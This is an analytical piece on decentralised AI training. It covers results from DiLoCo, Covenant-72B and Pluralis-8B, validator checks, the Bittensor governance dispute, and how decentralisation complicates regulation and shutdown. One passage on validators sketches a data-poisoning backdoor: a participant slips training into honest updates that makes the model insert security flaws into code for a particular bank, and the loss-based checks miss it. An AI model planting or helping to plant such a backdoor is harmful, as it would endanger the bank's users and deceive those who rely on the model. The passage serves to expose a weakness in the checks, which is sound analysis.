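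Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same amount of computing and data reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

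These models were tiny, and the method becomes less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo also requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, so people can't join with a single home computer if the model is too big for it. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) recommends running each copy on chips that are close together and have fast links. Spreading the chips across sites doesn't by itself spread their ownership, because the method is just as useful to a large company with several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could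 spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites.

### The runs so far

The table shows four models that groups trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report the scores in *Covenant-72B*. They work for or with Covenant AI, the company behind the third model. Pluralis measured its own model differently.

| Model and organiser | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Participants | General knowledge (MMLU) |
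|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved only, with up to 112 H100 chips | 32.7% |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved only, on its Psyche network | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone with the hardware | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards | No score |

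MMLU questions have four possible answers, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text in a data centre. That is an achievement for a group of strangers, but LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5 scores 89.5% in the Apertus team's tests, though the test settings differ.

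Covenant AI made the exchanges smaller as well as less frequent. It divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a record of what they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The reported upload limit was 110 megabits per second, but each participant's compressed contribution would be about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed, so the participants probably had faster connections than the report implies.

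Prime Intellect has also tried reinforcement learning over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines ran copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to generate practice attempts, and a smaller group used the scored attempts to update the model. Generating attempts suits scattered computers because a machine can keep producing useful ones with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its next and larger project, in a centralised setting.

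### The distance to the frontier

By a common estimate, training a model takes six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs, which were of similar size, had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4, xAI's leading model of that year. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

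Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the largest decentralised runs would match frontier runs in size in about five and a half years.

That seems unlikely. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which appeared 15 months earlier. At 20-fold growth a year, it would have used about 40 times as much. Two runs can't establish a new trend, but they suggest that the early pace was easier to keep up when the runs were tiny.

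Epoch AI also doubts that decentralised projects can collect enough chips. It compares them with two of the largest networks of volunteers and paid strangers:

- Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is close to what GPT-4 needed.
- The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

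On this basis, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow by 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. Bitcoin's network, the more optimistic comparison, reached that size by paying people to supply computing power. Decentralised training would need a similar source of money.

### How strangers get checked and paid

Covenant AI found its participants through Bittensor, a blockchain on which people earn a cryptocurrency called TAO for AI-related work. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers can keep. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each with its own task and token, and the Covenant run took place on Subnet 3.

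Anyone could submit changes to the model, so Covenant AI needed a way to reject useless ones. A program called a validator tested a sample of the submissions in each round. For each one, it measured the model's prediction error on a small batch of text before and after applying that participant's changes.

Each participant had to train on assigned text, which helped the validator catch copying. If Ana did her own work, her changes should reduce the error more on her assigned text than on other text, for example by 0.010 compared with 0.004. If they reduced it more on the other text, she would get a negative score, because she might have copied someone else's changes.

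The validator combined these results with quick checks on every participant and a running ranking. It then chose up to 20 contributions for each round and scaled down any that were unusually large. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes and 16.9 had theirs accepted.

These checks work well against laziness and crude sabotage, but a subtle attack could pass them. Suppose a participant trains honestly on the assigned text and also teaches the model to insert a security flaw whenever someone asks for code for a particular bank. The changes would still reduce the error on ordinary text, so the validator would accept them. Averaging them with 16 other contributions would weaken their effect, but the attacker could submit them again in every round. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can also have disloyal employees, but it knows the identity of everyone it employs.

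Participation was also expensive, even though entry was open. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Participants could decide whether to join, but Covenant AI chose the training text and the model's design, and changed the training settings during the run.

### A model that nobody holds in full

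Pluralis lets people with less expensive machines take part by giving each machine only a piece of the model. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Pluralis-8B had seven stages, each with several of the model's layers. A piece of text went to a machine in the first stage, which passed its results to one in the second, and so on. The last stage compared the model's prediction with the real text, and the corrections travelled back through the same machines.

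The results for one piece of text would normally take up 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. A typical contributor's machine needed about 0.3 seconds to process them. Pluralis designed the model so that the machines could send about a hundredth as much data and still reconstruct the full results. Machines that held the same stage also averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps to keep their copies from drifting too far apart.

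This approach should get easier with larger models. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

The public run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once near step 40,000, the model recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues found that the model learned almost as well as a comparison model in a data centre. But they trained the comparison model with the same compression and for less than half as long, so the result doesn't show how much the compression impaired learning.

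Pluralis wants to use this design to pay for open participation. If no participant ever holds all the weights, nobody can copy the model and sell access to it cheaply. Customers would have to use the contributors' network, and the contributors could share the income. An earlier Pluralis proposal, Unextractable Protocol Models, is meant to stop anyone from extracting the weights.

In the 2026 run, Pluralis itself still had access to all the pieces of the model, because it ran every machine in the first and last stages and four in each stage between them, and its services saved copies of the model during training. By the report's figures, its machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of the total computing capacity. If its other machines were of the same type, Pluralis supplied more than half.

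Pluralis also controlled who could join. It operated a program, the Authorizer, that checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned the machine to a stage and issued a temporary credential. The company could change the entry requirements during the run and remove a participant by refusing to renew the credential. Pluralis allowed about 60 contributors at a time. It received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. Most refusals were for lack of space. Contributors needed the Authorizer's approval, although Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless".

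Even if Pluralis gave up these powers, unextractable weights would have a serious drawback, because users can't run or further train a model themselves if it exists only in pieces. Covenant AI's users can do both because it published its weights under an open licence. If Pluralis's network raised its prices or changed its rules, users would have no fork to switch to. Contributors would have income to share only as long as users lacked that alternative.

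### Who controls Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after publishing its report on the model, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network while claiming to no longer run it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports four specific accusations from Dare. Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

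| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended the payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do this. He sold some of his subnet tokens, which affects payments as any holder's sale does |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that contained honest criticism, then restored the power |
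| He shut down the team's subnet infrastructure on his own authority | He didn't know what this meant |
| He put pressure on the team with large, visible token sales | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* asks whether Dare was a whistleblower or had abandoned his investors, and reports that Bittensor's subnets lost roughly $300 million in value within hours. People who held subnet tokens had good reason to be angry with Dare, whatever they thought of Steeves.

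Dare also made the broader accusation that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate, the three people who hold the keys to Bittensor's upgrades. Steeves didn't respond to this. Any two of the three can approve a change. Whether or not Steeves controls the other two, Bittensor's official documentation confirms that power is highly concentrated. It says that token holders have no vote on the blockchain, that an earlier senate no longer exists, and that the Triumvirate can carry out any privileged operation.

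Bittensor plans to add a second stage, in which other groups would review the Triumvirate's decisions. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, says that the system wasn't yet in use and warns that the review would provide no extra check until those groups had members. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that Steeves has promised decentralised governance before the end of the year. It also reports that the foundation behind Bittensor was still planning to spread the machines that run the blockchain among several organisations.

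Steeves responded to Dare's departure within hours, announcing that control of a subnet would in future depend on how firmly people had committed their tokens to it. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* explains that this could allow others to take over a subnet more than a year old. But somebody with the Triumvirate's powers first had to enable takeovers.

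Tokens are another source of influence. Validators lock up TAO as a stake, and those with larger stakes have more say over who gets paid. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reports that Yuma, a subsidiary of the crypto investor DCG, has more than $200 million staked. That is a very large holding, but measuring concentration would require knowing everyone's share. Token holders have no vote on upgrades, however evenly the tokens are distributed.

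Steeves's defence illustrates how tokens give their holders power without any special privilege. If selling a subnet's tokens reduces its income, anyone who holds a lot of them can put pressure on the team that depends on that income.

### Cost and suppliers

Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of chip capacity as a model trained in a data centre, so the same work required about 1.6 times as much capacity. The extra capacity may be acceptable if the chips would otherwise sit idle, but it is harder to justify if participants buy or rent them for the purpose. Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the public internet because they can afford more efficient data centres.

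The chips also come from the same supplier, Nvidia. Covenant AI asked for Nvidia's B200, and Pluralis lists only Nvidia graphics cards for its contributors. Many small owners are harder for a government to pressure than one large owner, but they depend on Nvidia and on US export rules just as Apertus does.

Covenant AI depended on Cloudflare as well. Participants shared their changes by uploading them to Cloudflare's storage service, and the others downloaded them from there. If Cloudflare had closed their accounts, the run would have stopped until they found a replacement.

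### When nobody is responsible

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training taking place in a few large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that these centres are easy to detect and belong to only a handful of organisations. A government can inspect them, require safety tests or order a company to stop. If thousands of people in fifty countries could train an equally powerful model, a government would have no obvious person or organisation to inspect or give orders to.

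Some supporters are drawn to decentralised training mainly because a network with no central operator would be much harder to shut down. That could protect people from an arbitrary government or a company that changed its mind. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government could cut off Claude Fable 5 by sending one company a letter.

But the freedom to ignore harmful orders also lets participants in a network ignore justified ones. Suppose they discover halfway through a run that the model is unusually good at designing pathogens. Some stop, but others continue because they get paid for each accepted contribution. If someone later uses the model to cause harm, each participant can say that they supplied a small fraction of the computing and followed the software's instructions. There would be no one in charge for the people harmed to remove, and no one with the power to put things right.

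Courts don't always accept that excuse. In 2023 a US court held that Ooki DAO, a crypto trading platform run by votes of its token holders, was an association that the government could sue. Enforcing a judgment against anonymous people in many countries is much harder, and compensation wouldn't undo the harm.

None of the models in the table presents this problem yet, because they are too weak and each had an organiser who could have stopped the training run or at least badly disrupted it. Pluralis could have switched off the first stage of its model, and Covenant AI ran the project that chose which contributions counted. Having such organisers makes the networks less decentralised than their supporters' goals suggest, but also easier to hold responsible.

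A future run could disperse power and still leave someone responsible. Rules set before training started could let any four of, say, seven named organisations in different countries pause the run. The organisations could publish their reasons and have no power to change the model or take anyone's payments. One government or company couldn't easily stop such a run, but people with evidence of danger would know whom to ask. The pause would have to come before the weights were public.
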